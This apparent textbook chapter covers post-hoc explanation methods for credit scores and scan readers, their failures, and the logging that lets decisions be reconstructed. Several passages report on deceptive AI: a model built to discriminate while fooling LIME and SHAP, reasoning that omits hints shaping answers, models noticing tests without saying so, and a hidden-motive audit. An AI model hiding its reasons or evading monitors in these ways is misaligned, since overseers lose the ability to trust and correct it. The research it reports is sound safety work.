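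An inaccurate system can be trustworthy if its provider is open about the errors and they are acceptable for the job. Software whose alarms are right only 16 per cent of the time may be good enough for moving scans up a radiologist's list. But if a system is too inaccurate for its job, openness cannot make up for that. If 5 per cent of borrowers default, a score that gives every applicant a 5 per cent risk is well calibrated, easy to explain and not misleading, but it cannot help the bank decide who should get a loan.

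## Choosing an explanation method and checking that it is true to the model

A test on past loans shows the bank how often its credit score is right, but not why a particular applicant was turned down. To find a reason, the bank can switch to an interpretable model, or keep an opaque one and add a post-hoc explanation of each output. Post-hoc methods are popular because they work with almost any model, but they nearly always produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

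### Models that need no separate explanation

Besides scorecards, interpretable models include short decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, and additive models, which work out a separate amount for each feature (an item of input, such as income) and add the amounts up. In all of these models the calculation is the explanation, so nobody has to check whether the two match.

Cynthia Rudin, who favours simple models for high-stakes decisions, also objects to explaining opaque ones afterwards. In a 2019 article, she pointed out that if an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case. If it always agreed, the bank would not need the opaque model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) quotes her warning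 that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". The bank could avoid the problem with a good enough scorecard, but any explanation of the hospital's scan reader has to be post-hoc.

Even with a scorecard, the "main reason" for a refusal depends on what the applicant is compared with. Say she gets 10 of a possible 50 points for income and 5 of a possible 20 for time at her address, while a typical applicant gets 20 and 18. She lost most on income compared with the maximum (40 points against 15), but most on time at her address compared with a typical applicant (13 points against 10). Both statements are true, so the bank should make clear which comparison it has used.

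### SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals

An attribution method gives each feature a share of the credit or blame for one output. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The method adds a feature to every possible combination of the others and averages the change in the output:

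$$\phi_j = \sum_{J \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $J$ is a combination that leaves out feature $j$, and $v(J)$ is the model's average output with the features in $J$ set to the applicant's values. The fraction gives equal weight to every possible order of adding the features.

Take a simplified credit score that uses only income and time at the address, and gives an approval score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.50 with no feature known, 0.30 with the applicant's income, 0.45 with her address and 0.15 with both. There are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

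$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.30 - 0.50) + (0.15 - 0.45)\bigr] = -0.25$$

$$\phi_{\text{address}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.45 - 0.50) + (0.15 - 0.30)\bigr] = -0.10$$

The two attributions add up to −0.35, exactly the difference between her score and the average. A loan officer could tell her that her income lowered her score two and a half times as much as her address did.

But the result depends on which applicants the bank compares her with. The software gets the figure of 0.30 by putting her income into other applicants' records, running the model on each and averaging the results. If the bank uses only the records of approved applicants, the four figures might be 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.15. Income then gets −0.275 and address −0.375, so her address becomes the main reason, even though neither calculation contains a mistake.

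LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, approximates the model's behaviour near one case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the most similar copies counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Somebody has to decide how wide a neighbourhood of similar records to use. In the eleven-number network for the loan decision, longer residence lowers the score of applicants like her but raises it for people with more income and less debt. If the neighbourhood is wide enough to include both groups, LIME's explanation may show that longer residence helps her.

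A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without disclosing the model. In the eleven-number network, any one of three changes would have got the applicant her loan: an income of 0.45 instead of 0.40, a debt of 0.56 instead of 0.60, or a more recent house move that made her time at the address 0.17 instead of 0.50. All three explanations are true, but a bank would probably not volunteer the third, because it would look foolish for marking her down for staying longer at one address.

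For a scan, an attribution method usually produces a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that supposedly raised the probability of a bleed. This helps a radiologist more when the model flags a bleed than when it misses one. The man with the headache got a low probability, and there may be no particular part of his scan that accounts for it.

### How explanations fail, and who gains from it

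Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, ran four attribution methods on one model's prediction about one person. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to the ninth. They argue that there is no way to tell which is right, because a complicated model has no unique answer to how much each feature contributed. Checks can identify a method that ignores the model altogether, but they can't determine which of two reasonable methods is better.

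Explanations can also change when the predictions don't. On a set of diabetes data, a simple linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP could still explain the same prediction quite differently for the two models. In German credit data, each person had more than 100 counterfactuals. Of those that worked for a typical person under one model, fewer than half worked under another model that had reached the same decision. An applicant who follows the bank's advice could therefore be rejected again if the scoring company has replaced its model in the meantime.

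Bordt and colleagues trained two classifiers of the same kind on breast cancer data. One was trained on the correct labels and reached 96 per cent accuracy. The other was trained on random labels, so it had nothing to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a doctor can't judge a model by whether its explanations look sensible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares results like this to a well-known false finding in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis detected brain activity supposedly related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. In AI, several kinds of method similarly produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights.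 Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, and to test it against a specific alternative.

How much this matters depends on who provides the explanation. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the truth about the model, from adversarial ones, where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The software firm and the radiologist both want to find bleeds, so until a patient sues, a bad explanation is at worst an honest mistake. The bank and the refused applicant have opposing interests from the start. If one method attributes the refusal to her income and another to her neighbourhood, the bank will prefer the first, since the second might suggest ethnic discrimination, and it can choose the first without falsifying anything.

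A developer can also commit fraud by designing a model to mislead explanation methods. SHAP and LIME run the model on artificial records, many of which don't resemble any real person's. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on real records but used a harmless feature on artificial ones. LIME and SHAP usually attributed its decisions to the harmless feature.

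Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to give the provider this much discretion should insist on an interpretable model. A regulator could reduce this discretion by fixing the method, its settings and the comparison group before any applicant asks for a reason. But the scoring company could still choose among equally accurate models with different explanations, so the conclusion holds for decisions where that freedom is unacceptable.

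### What attributions cannot reveal

Many people read an attribution as advice, taking a minus sign next to income to mean that more income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this reading can fail badly for any method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average, as −0.25 and −0.10 did above. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own part. SHAP and integrated gradients, another common method, have both properties.

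The eleven-number network shows how this happens. Compare the applicant with a man whose income is 0.7, debt 0.2 and time at his address 0.2. His score is 1.152 and hers is −0.107. With him as the only comparison, SHAP divides the gap of −1.259 like this:

| Feature | Attribution | Effect on her score of a small increase |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.618 | Rises by 2.45 per unit |
| Debt | −0.705 | Falls by 2.77 per unit |
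| Time at address | +0.063 | Falls by 0.29 per unit |

Staying longer at her address would lower her score, even though the plus sign in the last row suggests that her longer residence helped her and that staying would help more. SHAP gets the plus sign from mixed records, such as one with her income and his debt, for which a longer stay does raise the score. The attribution correctly describes how length of residence affects the scores of these imaginary people, but not how it affects hers, which is what she wanted to know.

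The theorem makes the point general. Someone looks at an attribution and tries to tell whether the model behaves in one way near the applicant or in another, for instance whether more income raises or lowers her score. Over all the models the company might be using, the worst-case performance of any such test satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves this, with 50 per cent for each. The proof changes the model only on inputs far from the applicant's. These changes can give the attribution any value without affecting how the model treats people like her. Two models that treat people like her in opposite ways can therefore have identical attributions.

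The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around her value and that the comparison group includes someone outside that range. It also assumes that the company's possible models include ones that behave in any way near her and consist of a couple of flat pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily satisfy this second assumption, but linear scorecards don't, and most attribution methods describe scorecards correctly.

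The theorem covers the worst case, so SHAP may still be useful for a particular credit score. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested how well explanation methods could show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance which method will work without knowing a lot about the model.

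Attributions to single features can also fail when a group of features is correlated, as income and rent usually are. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that this can happen even for extremely simple functions, and that attributing the output to groups of features can succeed where single features fail. Group attributions suit the scan reader, since a radiologist has more use for a marked region than for the brightness of a single pixel.

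### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. To find out whether a feature matters, one tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the real one and checks whether the output ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the input, this test never raises a false alarm, and

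$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a 5 per cent change in the input and a 1 per cent change in the output, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs have at least a 92 per cent chance of finding a feature that matters. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features may change together, and the researchers estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

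A scoring company can run a small model 20,000 times in a few seconds. The applicant has no access to the model, so she has only one decision and one explanation to work from.

### When an explanation adds anything to the decision

Günther and colleagues ask what the applicant can learn in that position. They begin with all the models that, as far as she knows, the company might be using. The company's refusal rules some of them out, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is "informative" if, for some sample of other people, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of decisions than the refusal alone allowed. This requirement is weak, but an explanation that merely repeated the decision would fail it despite being perfectly faithful.

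Results have been proved for four explanation methods, assuming tabular data with continuous features. One of these methods, anchors, produces a rule that covers the applicant, such as "income below 0.5 and debt above 0.4", and gives the share of similar people with the same outcome.

| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if she also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of the score at her record) | Any smooth function, even with a known maximum slope | The slope has a maximum and cannot change abruptly |
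| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a limited depth, or no smaller change would have worked |

A deep enough tree can give the applicant one decision and everyone slightly different from her another. She learns that an income of 0.45 would have been enough, but 0.46 might not have been. The guarantee in the last row removes this doubt only for people closer to her than the counterfactual, who would all be refused too. The software used in practice to search for counterfactuals rarely offers this guarantee.

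SHAP can fail this test even when its explanation is exactly right. In an additive model, it recovers each feature's contribution relative to the average. But if those contributions can vary without limit from one applicant to the next, we can't infer one applicant's from another's. Collecting more applicants' explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

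The standard behind these results is strict, because it includes only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. She could reasonably guess that a lender's score does not jump wildly between an income of 0.45 and 0.46, and she would often be right. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only probable to future work, and accept that uninformative explanations can help engineers find bugs. They suggest giving people some information about the model's stability with the explanation. For example, the bank could promise that a higher income never lowers the score, if someone has checked that this is true.

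### Auditing without access to the model

A consumer group might try to catch a dishonest bank by pooling the decisions and explanations that many applicants received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much data this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within some region around the applicant. An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations has to find other applicants in the same region and check whether the rule matches the decisions they received.

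The number of applicants needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. With many features, that share can be tiny. If an explanation covers people in the middle half of the population on each of 20 independent features, it covers $0.5^{20}$ of the population, or about one person in a million. To find 30 such people, the consumer group would have to collect about 31 million applications.

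The lower bound is for the worst case, and the auditor can do better when the regions are large. Auditing Anchors explanations may be manageable for tables with few features. SHAP falls outside the analysis because it doesn't specify a region in which its attributions should hold. Even an explanation that passes the audit could mislead people in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model, such as its full specification or the training data. If explanations are meant to let outsiders check on the bank, they are therefore a poor substitute for disclosing such information, at least to a regulator.

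### The reasons a language model writes

The bank could have a language model read the whole application and write a recommendation. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers and will produce a justification on request. These explanations are easy to read, but the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and they might not describe the computation that produced the answer.

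In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning is faithful by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a hint changed a model's answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and the reasoning of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39 per cent. In the bank's case, the hint could be an applicant's foreign-sounding name, and the written recommendation might discuss only her debts.

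Another Anthropic study that year traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that description from human writing.

Newer models' written reasoning may be even less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can reach its answer without the written steps, those steps are weaker evidence of how it got there.

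### Reading a model's internal activity

The alternative is to examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from its input before it produces any words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate them. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

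Anthropic used the method to look for cases where a model had registered that it was being tested but had not written this down. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while coding, such as deleting important files, the translations showed signs of this 16 per cent of the time, although the written output never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations, so the method does not find these signs everywhere.

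In another experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked automated auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the translations, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. The translations helped considerably, but the auditors still missed the motive in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

The translations can also be wrong. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not occur in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness. A translation can help the second copy rebuild the numbers even if it is not true as a human reader would understand it. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many translations and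 try to confirm them by other methods. A bank should not base a refusal letter on a single translation.

Interpretability teams at two leading AI laboratories have moved away from seeking a full understanding of how neural networks work. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team now favours research likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

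Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that networks use the same unit for unrelated ideas, partly because a famous unit in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this mostly to fixable problems in the design of early networks and in the tools for studying them. Almost none of the units in the last layer of one early image model made sense to researchers, but with later design improvements at least 99 per cent do. He calls his view a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, and the bank could learn what each unit responds to, it would still have to work out how a huge number of units combined to produce one refusal.

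### Putting an explanation to the test

The bank should write down the question it wants answered, and the method, settings and comparison group it will use, before it looks at any refusals. This prevents it from trying several methods and keeping the answer it likes best. It can then test the chosen method on a few hundred past cases.

The most useful test is to change the inputs and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In the eleven-number network, the attributions suggest that longer residence helps the applicant. Raising her time at the address from 0.50 to 0.60 lowers her score from −0.107 to −0.136, so that reading is wrong. When the software raises an alarm on a scan, the hospital can replace the highlighted area with normal-looking tissue, and then do the same to other areas of equal size. If the probability of a bleed falls from 0.82 to 0.21 when the highlighted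 area is replaced, but barely changes when the others are, the heat map probably shows what mattered. A plain black square would be a worse replacement, because no real scan contains one and the software might react to the square itself.

If the software missed a bleed, the hospital could paste a bleed from another scan into the same place. If the software still gives a low probability of a bleed, it has a blind spot there, whatever the explanation for the original scan looked like.

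Methods that rely on random samples can give different answers each time, and with 20 features SHAP usually has to sample from more than a million combinations. The bank should repeat each explanation, say 20 times. If income comes out as the main reason 11 times and debt 9 times, the method can't reliably rank the two. More samples may fix this, but they won't remove differences between the explanations of two equally accurate models, so the bank should also compare explanations before and after each retraining.

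Comparing methods also helps, but disagreement is more informative than agreement. If SHAP and LIME give opposite signs for the same feature, someone has to look more closely. Agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients is only weak evidence that the explanation is true to the model, since both methods have the properties that Bilodeau and colleagues showed can make explanations unreliable.

The hospital and the bank can also try a method on a model whose workings they know. For example, the scoring company could secretly add a rule that deducts points for one postcode and see whether the method finds it. The test model should be about as complex as the real one, because a method that works on a simple scorecard may fail on a neural network. Another check is to try the method on a model that has learned nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image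 classifiers with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same heat maps, which means those maps depended more on the image than on the model.

No combination of these tests proves that an explanation is faithful, and a faithful explanation may still mislead people about the world. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model that uses a patient's age when the real cause of the disease is smoking, which nobody recorded. An explanation citing age would be true to the model but would mislead the patient about the cause.

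Bordt and colleagues also argue that testing often makes the explanation unnecessary, because anyone who can run the model on changed inputs can examine its decisions directly. This is largely true for the loan. If the bank has recalculated the score with an income of 0.45 and the application passed, the bank can tell the applicant that without mentioning SHAP. Attributions and heat maps can still help an engineer decide which of hundreds of inputs to change first.

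## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

Recalculating the refused applicant's score with a higher income requires the model that scored her and the figures it used. By the time she complains, the scoring company may have replaced the model and the bank may have corrected her file. Nobody can then check the decision unless the two companies saved the original model and figures.

### What to save

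| Item | In the hospital case | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Software release and a fingerprint of the weights | Nobody knows which model to test |
| Input | The scan as the model received it, after any resizing or filtering | An expert may test a different image |
| Output and confidence | The probability as well as the message on the screen | A near miss looks the same as a confident mistake |
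| Settings | The alarm threshold, and who last changed it | The provider and the hospital can blame each other |
| Training-data provenance | Where the training scans came from and who labelled them | Nobody can check whether the model learned from patients like him |
| Human response | Who saw the output, when, and what they did | The software's influence on the diagnosis is a guess |
| Later changes | Software updates and corrections to the report | People may mistake today's system for the one that ran |

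The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight in the model changes the hash. A version number is weaker evidence, because an engineer can alter a model and forget to change its number.

The provenance of the training data is the same for every scan that a given version of the software reads, so one description per version is enough. That description supports only general conclusions. If the training data included just a dozen bleeds in patients on blood thinners, the software is probably weak on such patients, but that would not prove that this weakness is why it missed this man's bleed.

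### A log entry for the missed bleed

Here is an invented log for the man with the headache, with the hashes shortened:

```
CASE 7F3A-2291

2029-03-14
21:42:07  INPUT     head CT, 36 slices, scanner 2, hash 9c41e7b0
21:42:09  MODEL     scan reader 3.4.1, weights hash 51da08c2
21:42:09  SETTINGS  alarm threshold 0.30 (set by A-07, 2029-01-11)
21:42:31  OUTPUT    probability of bleed 0.08, no alarm
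22:16:40  VIEW      R-112 opened scan, software result on screen
22:17:28  VIEW      R-112 closed scan
22:17:51  REPORT    R-112 signed "no bleeding seen"

2029-03-16
09:05:12  AMEND     R-031 changed report to "bleed, left side"

2029-04-02
03:00:00  UPDATE    scan reader 3.4.1 replaced by 3.5.0
```

| Question | What the log establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which version ran? | 3.4.1, with a hash to check it against | Whether the provider should have replaced it sooner |
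| Did the radiologist see an alarm? | No, because 0.08 was below the threshold | Whether she noticed the low probability, or gave it any weight |
| How long did she look? | She had the scan open for 48 seconds | Whether she was looking at it all that time, and at which slices |
| Why was the probability so low? | Nothing | Everything |

The settings line could matter more than any other. Suppose the provider delivered the software with a threshold of 0.05. The man's scan would then have raised an alarm if user A-07 had not raised the threshold in January, and the patient's lawyer would want to ask A-07 the reason for the change.

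The log provides the exact scan and version, so an expert can paste a bleed into the image or change the threshold and see what happens. Even if the hospital also saved the output of every unit in the network, it could not fill in the last row, because a complete calculation need not contain a reason anyone can use, as the eleven-number loan model showed.

The patient may also suspect that the hospital edited the log. To make this harder, each entry can include the hash of the one before it:

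$$h_n = H(e_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry and $H$ is the program that computes the hash. If someone later changes the closing time to make 48 seconds look like 148, that entry's hash changes, and so do all the later ones. The hospital could still recompute the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash every night to an outsider, such as its insurer. These measures don't stop anyone from recording something false in the first place.

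### What the AI Act requires

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains a consolidated text of the Act. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before releasing the system and keep it up to date. The contents listed in Annex IV include the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, any pre-trained models from other companies, the origin and labelling of the training data, and signed and dated test reports. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. The provider must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system's release.

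Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The stated purposes do not include helping an injured person prove a claim.

The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when the system was used, the database it searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For systems that read medical scans or score credit, the Act requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A software firm could argue that this does not require logging the radiologist's identity or how long she had the scan open.

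Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks must keep theirs with the records that financial services law already requires. If the patient spends seven months in hospital and rehabilitation before he sees a lawyer, the log may be gone, although product liability claims can remain possible for up to ten years. He could argue that six months was not an "appropriate" period for a scan reader, but winning that argument would not recover the log.

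These duties may not apply at all to the scan reader in the example, because it went on the market in 2027, before they take effect for medical devices. The hospital should therefore put its logging requirements in the contract, whatever the Act requires.

### Draft standards for AI logs

Two technical standards are meant to add detail: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it and relates it to Article 12. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to get the AI Act's standards ready by the end of 2026. But Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international text had only just become a final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The European draft carries a warning that it may change without notice.

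The drafts show which events the experts wanted logged. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the international draft calls for log entries during routine operation, when automated monitoring detects something, and when a person intervenes. The contents list in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), from Germany's standards body, gives examples such as software errors, attacks, inputs the model was not built for, and drift.

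The log entries that matter for the missed bleed are routine ones. The man's scan caused no software error or alarm, and it probably looked like any other head scan, so a log that recorded only problems would contain nothing about him.

VDE also notes that the international draft does not require a fixed format, so the hospital's log and the software firm's log may label the same scan differently. The two organisations need to agree on a shared case number to match the entries later.

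### Running the decision again

If the hospital has the scan and the settings, and someone has kept version 3.4.1, an engineer can run that version on the scan again and should get 0.08. The result may differ slightly on another machine, because computers round numbers and different chips may add them in a different order. A change from 0.0800 to 0.0803 would not matter to the patient, but a change of that size could affect a loan applicant who missed the cut-off by less.

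Language models are harder to rerun because they usually choose each word at random from the likely ones. Suppose a bank uses one to write recommendations and reruns a rejected application 100 times, and the model recommends refusal 62 times. The applicant learns that chance played a large part in her refusal, which the log of a single run could not show. The bank must also save the original text, because the reruns do not show what the loan officer read. If the bank runs the model on its own machines, it can save the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, and often repeat the run exactly.

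A company cannot rerun a decision once the provider has deleted the old weights. Annex IV requires descriptions of a system and its versions but does not list a copy of the weights. A scoring company could therefore have ten years of thorough documentation and still be unable to recalculate last year's score.

### When an update changes the answer

Suppose the engineer also runs the man's scan through version 3.5.0, which gives it a probability of 0.61. The update clearly changed the result, but the radiologists may not know why. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term in its title for cases in which even expert users cannot explain why a new version gives a different output for the same input. Hatherley introduced the term in earlier work, which also covered copies of one product that behave differently at two hospitals.

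They describe several ways this happens. The provider may never have recorded what it changed. It may have recorded the change in documents the radiologist cannot find, or has no time to read with a patient waiting. Or she may read them and learn only that the provider "recalibrated the output layer". Better logs solve only the first problem.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that telling users about every update would bury the important changes, while telling them nothing would leave them relying on habits formed with the old version. Stopping updates would let performance decline. The AI Act requires a new assessment for substantial modifications, but many smaller changes can still affect how far a user should rely on the output. They propose that providers track several properties of a system, such as its accuracy for particular groups, and notify the people affected when any of these properties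 changes by more than a set threshold.

Average accuracy would be a poor basis for those thresholds because it can rise even when the new version misses cases the old one caught. Suppose the firm runs both versions on 5,000 old scans with known answers. Version 3.5.0 corrects 45 of the old version's mistakes and makes 20 new ones, so its accuracy rises by half a percentage point. If 15 of the 20 new mistakes are thin bleeds along the skull that 3.4.1 caught, the radiologists need to know before they use 3.5.0. The firm can find this out by listing the scans on which the versions disagree, without understanding how either model works.

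Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and a provider has a reason to set them high. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the proposal with a medical example, but it hasn't been tested in practice, so it is not known whether busy radiologists would read the notices.

### Models from other companies

If the bank sends applications over the internet to a supplier's language model, it may not have a copy of the model. It sees only what it sent and what came back, and the supplier can replace the model without changing its name. The bank should ask for a fixed version, notice before the supplier withdraws it, and a way to rerun disputed cases after that.

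Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, found that companies supplying data, models, computing power and finished AI products to one another often document little about whom they depend on, which makes it easy for each to assume that another is responsible. They also explain that tracing is mathematically difficult because different inputs can produce the same output, so an output cannot always be traced back to a single source. If the bank knows only that two suppliers' risk points add up to 7, it cannot tell whether they gave 3 and 4 or 2 and 5.

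The bank can avoid that problem by recording each supplier's contribution at the time. The problem is harder to solve for training data, because one company's model may have learned from the outputs of another company's model, whose own training data may be unknown. A log can show which models handled an application but not which of millions of training examples led to the refusal.

The AI Act relies on contracts to cover component suppliers. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Articles 19 and 26 require the high-risk system's provider and deployer to keep logs, so a company that only supplies a component may delete its own logs sooner unless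 its contract forbids this.

### The crash data Tesla could not find

*Benavides v. Tesla*, the case about the fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, involved a long dispute over a missing record. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers immediately after the 2019 crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. The snapshot showed what the car's cameras had detected. The victims' lawyers spent years trying to get it, but Tesla said it did not have it.

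Tesla should have been able to find the snapshot. According to a 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the company said its staff can search for a snapshot by the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip. In 2024 the lawyers recovered the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, and a hacker working for them examined a copy of its contents. Within minutes he found the data and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

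Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with testimony from a manager on its Autopilot team, who said someone had probably deleted the copy in the central database. The judge, Beth Bloom, did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay what the victims had spent on recovering it.

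The victims' lawyers had been preparing for trial without the snapshot. With it, they could show the jury that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and had still planned a path through the parked truck. At 62 miles per hour, the car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The lawyers argued that the car should have warned the driver. Tesla argued that the same video showed he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The record showed what the software had detected and when, but not why it planned that path or who was to blame.

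Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because the judge had let the jury hear evidence about the data. She refused, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury, but a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a significant effect.

The victims were lucky that the police still had the computer. When Tesla suggested switching it on to see what was on it, the hacker objected, because that could have started an update that overwrote the data. A hospital that learns of a serious miss should likewise copy its logs and suspend scheduled deletions and updates before anyone starts investigating.

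### What the records cost

Hospitals have little reason to cite storage as an obstacle to keeping these records. At two bytes per brightness value, a scan of 36 slices takes up about 19 megabytes, so 20,000 scans a year take up less than 400 gigabytes. The hospital already keeps the scans for medical reasons, and the log needs only their hashes. If each scan's log entry takes two kilobytes, a year of entries takes up about 40 megabytes. Storage is a more serious cost for a carmaker that wants to keep video from every journey.

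Providers have better reasons to protect trade secrets, since a competitor could copy a model from its weights. Under Article 21, authorities can demand documentation and logs but must keep them confidential. For a private dispute, the scoring company could deposit each version of its model with an independent firm that reruns disputed cases and reports only the results. This would also help if the company went bankrupt. The Act requires member states to keep the company's documentation available in that case, but it does not mention old weights.

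Companies may also worry that their records will help the other side. The 48 seconds could hurt the radiologist, and the threshold change could hurt the hospital. If the software firm's own logs show 30 earlier misses of the same kind, the firm will struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. But a company cannot know in advance whom a record will help. Tesla's lawyer, for example, called the snapshot "an amazingly helpful piece of information" for Tesla. Keeping few records is also risky, because EU courts may presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

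Loss of privacy is the hardest drawback of logging to reduce, because the details that make a log useful are often personal. The bank's log contains the applicant's finances, and deleting her name does not help much if her income, address history and date of application identify her. VDE's summary of the international draft calls for recording user identities only where privacy permits, and for storing long-term only the logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes. A hospital does not know on the day of a scan which logs those will be, so it could keep everything for the period in which patients can sue, but open a case's records only after a complaint or a known error.

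The same log also lets the hospital monitor its staff. A manager could use viewing times to rank radiologists by speed, which would encourage the kind of hurried reading that leads to missed bleeds. A radiologist who knows that the hospital records viewing times can also leave scans open longer without looking at them more carefully.

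## Getting people to rely on the system only when it is right

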